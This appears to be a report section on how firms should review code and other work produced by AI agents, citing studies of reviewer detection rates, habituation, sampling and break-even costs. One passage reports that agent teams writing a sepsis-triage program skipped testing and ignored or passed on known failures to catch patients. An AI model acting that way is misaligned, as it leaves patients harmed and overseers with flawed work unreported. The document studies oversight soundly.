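People catch problems that automatic tests miss. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) to judge 296 changes by AI agents without knowing who had written them. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written.

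That adjustment was large. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted, so reviewers often disagree about what is good enough. The newest model in the test was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the first tenth and the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

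Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably stopped looking closely, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more and had less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) later found the same rise in approvals but not the expected decline in the language of the comments. A firm could check whether its own reviewers still look closely by occasionally planting a known error and recording whether they find it.

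### How many errors AI reviewers find

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to public projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its first five comments in 71.9 per cent of cases and cost about $3 per review. A model released about five months earlier did so in 47.7 per cent of cases.

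Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change and had missed the other half. The AI found 79.6 per cent of the bugs people had caught and, more usefully, 64.2 per cent of those they had missed. Yang and colleagues say that people and AI together would catch 82.1 per cent. This is the average of 100 per cent for the bugs people had caught and 64.2 per cent for the others, so it reflects the even split the researchers built into the test and does not estimate what a typical team would catch.

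AI reviewers' detection rate was up to 25.5 per cent lower on 800 changes from two large private codebases than on public projects. More of the bugs in the private codebases were impossible to recognise without knowing the rest of the project. Some of the public projects may also have been in the models' training data. The test did not count false alarms.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on errors that were harder to catch. They gave the reviewers 90 code changes by agents, all of which had passed a standard set of tests. Stricter tests and a further check showed that 55 were wrong. The table gives the share of wrong changes that each reviewer rejected at two settings for how much work the model does before answering.

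| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% |

The reviewers wrongly rejected about 9 per cent of the correct changes, averaged over all models and settings. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have required something that the original request did not, so some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable approvals. Two of the three researchers work on a product that uses AI review, although the results are not favourable to it.

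The detection rates are probably lower than in the study by Yang and colleagues partly because the tests had already removed the obvious errors. The same will happen wherever a firm adds a review after other checks. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of all errors may catch a much smaller share of those that survive testing, and the lower figure is the one to use when deciding whether the extra review is worth it.

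Managers who use one model to check another also need to know whether a model misses the kinds of error it makes itself. The evidence on this is limited. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments, each with five short functions, in which detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Detection depended on the model family and on how much specialist knowledge was needed to find the bug, such as how insurers divide an annual premium.

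*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 real code changes. Of the places the tools flagged, 93.4 per cent were flagged by only one tool, and none by all four. This suggests that different tools find different bugs, but it could also mean that many of the flags were false alarms, which would rarely coincide. A proper test would have each model review its own work and other models' work, with known errors in both.

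### When each reviewer relies on the others

Deming worried that when several people inspect the same item, each will rely on the others, so adding reviewers may not catch more errors. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 40 per cent of errors. Two such reviewers who work independently miss only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If each relies on the other and misses 65 per cent, together they miss 42 per cent (0.65 × 0.65), slightly more than one careful reviewer.

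Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar among AI agents. They asked either one agent or a team to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager agent and eight coding agents, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

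With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those of a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and no more than about 5 with the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed that it missed patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to someone else. Differences in testing, noticing and trying to fix the problem statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

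Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning a reviewer to each coding agent, having the coding agents review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one agent responsible worked better. In one version, the researchers told the manager to name a safety lead, who could change any part of the program. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The table shows how many more sepsis cases the program caught than an ordinary team's program did, after adjusting for the model.

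| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 |

A safety lead without the document gave uneven results with two of the five models, and using both was the most reliable. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were only 3 to 17 points and were less clearly due to shirked responsibility. All the models were Anthropic's. The experiment measured how agents weighed two conflicting goals, so it doesn't give a detection rate for ordinary bugs. Still, the results give managers a reason to make one reviewer, human or AI, answerable for the whole result before adding more reviewers.

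### Can people keep up?

In *Code review is theater now*, Bristowe argues that human review can no longer be the main safeguard. He says that agents submit changes faster than people can read them, and that a reviewer who took no part in the reasoning can check the form of the code but not whether it should exist. He proposes writing a firm's requirements into automatic checks that every release must pass, and keeping human review for teaching and design questions. Bristowe works for Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing code.

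Osmani agrees that nobody can read every line any more, but he thinks that because agents have made code easy to write, deciding whether to trust it is "the most leveraged skill in software". An agent usually discards its reasoning when it finishes, so the reviewer may be the first person to work out what a change is for. Osmani wants agents to record their goals and the options they ruled out. He would have AI reviewers make the first pass and save people's attention for changes that could do serious harm.

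Both writers cite alarming figures on delays and defects. Many of these come from companies that sell tools for the problem, as Osmani points out, so they are useful mainly as leads for independent research. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, people reviewed a growing share of agents' changes, so volume has not ended human review there, although a recorded approval doesn't show that anyone read the code.

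The experiments support part of each argument. Human reviewers miss about half of planted flaws, so a firm can't rely on them as its last defence. But the maintainers in METR's study found serious problems in code that had passed its tests, so automatic checks were not enough either, at least for the agents of 2025.

Osmani describes a programmer, Kun Chen, who works alone and submits around 40 changes a day while hardly reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans beforehand and runs automatic checks afterwards. Osmani thinks this approach makes sense for him but would be dangerous for a team with many users.

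### Reviewing a sample

A firm that can't review everything can review a random sample. In *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, Pan proposes judging similar pieces of work in batches, as factories do with deliveries. If a sample contains too many errors, people review the rest of the batch and look at the agent's other recent work. Pan thinks this is better than reading whatever looks important, because with a sample the firm knows how much it has checked and can see when the error rate changes.

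Suppose agents write thousands of similar customer-service summaries each week. A reviewer reads 50 of them and accepts the batch if no more than one has an error. The chance of accepting the batch depends on the true error rate and on how good the reviewer is:

| True error rate | Chance of acceptance if the reviewer catches every error | Chance if the reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 88% |
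| 5% | 28% | 56% |
| 10% | 3% | 19% |

Reviewing a sample is a good way to detect that something has gone badly wrong, but it works less well when the reviewer misses errors. If the firm doesn't adjust the reviewer's count for missed errors, it will also underestimate the error rate. When the true rate is 5 per cent, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors will report about 3 per cent.

Sampling does little to stop any particular error. If the batch passes, every error in the unread summaries reaches a customer. An error that occurs once in 10,000 summaries will appear in a weekly sample of 50 about once every four years, and the reviewer may not recognise it. Random samples are therefore a poor defence against rare disasters, such as the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests. They also work badly when an agent rarely does the same job twice.

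Osmani instead proposes sorting work by risk. A change to a payment system would get tests and a review by two different AIs and the person responsible for that system, while a minor change to settings would get an automatic check and a quick look. Pan objects that people tend to choose large and familiar changes to review, when the worst error may be in a small one. A firm can combine the two methods by reviewing everything it considers dangerous and a random sample of the rest. If reviewers keep finding serious errors in the sample, the firm is sorting its work badly.

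### When a review pays for itself

Deming's break-even rule, adjusted for missed errors, gives the error rate above which review is worth its cost. Suppose it costs $20 to review a piece of work, and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors. If an escaped error costs $400, review pays when the error rate is higher than:

20 ÷ (0.6 × 400) = 0.083, or 8.3 per cent

If an escaped error costs $100,000, the break-even rate is:

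20 ÷ (0.6 × 100,000) = 0.00033, or 0.033 per cent

That is about one error in 3,000 pieces of work. The break-even rate also moves with the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Break-even error rate, $400 error | Break-even error rate, $100,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 0.022% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 0.033% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 0.067% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.2% |

Halving the share of errors a reviewer catches doubles the error rate at which review breaks even. If agents make errors in 10 per cent of tasks and each error costs $400, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of them is worth the money, but one who catches 30 per cent is not. If each error costs $100,000, even a reviewer who catches 10 per cent is worth keeping.

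A cheap AI review can change whether a human review is worth adding. Suppose the AI review costs $3 and catches 70 per cent of errors, close to the best result in the study by Yang and colleagues. If 10 per cent of tasks contain an error and each error costs $400, the AI review prevents $28 of losses per task (0.1 × 0.7 × 400). Errors then remain in only 3 per cent of tasks, below the 8.3 per cent needed for a human review to pay for itself. If each error costs $100,000, however, 3 per cent is far above the break-even rate, so a human review is still worth adding even if the remaining errors are so subtle that a person catches only a tenth of them.

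These calculations leave out what the firm learns from reviews. Hunter thinks programmers should spend more of a code review asking why an error occurred, and whether to change a checklist, a written convention or the tests so that it doesn't happen again. He would also review less work from programmers whose records show they don't need the review. A manager can treat agents the same way, as long as the record covers the same model and kind of work.

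Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's tasks contain a $400 error. A $20 review that catches 60 per cent of errors saves $12 on average, so the firm loses $800 on 100 reviews. Those reviews also find about three errors. If two of them come from the same gap in the agent's instructions, and closing the gap lowers the error rate from 5 to 4 per cent, the agent will make ten fewer errors in its next 1,000 tasks. If the firm doesn't review those tasks, this saves $4,000, five times the loss on the reviews. The firm will probably learn less from the next 100 reviews, so it could then review only a small sample until it changes the model or gives the agent a new kind of work.
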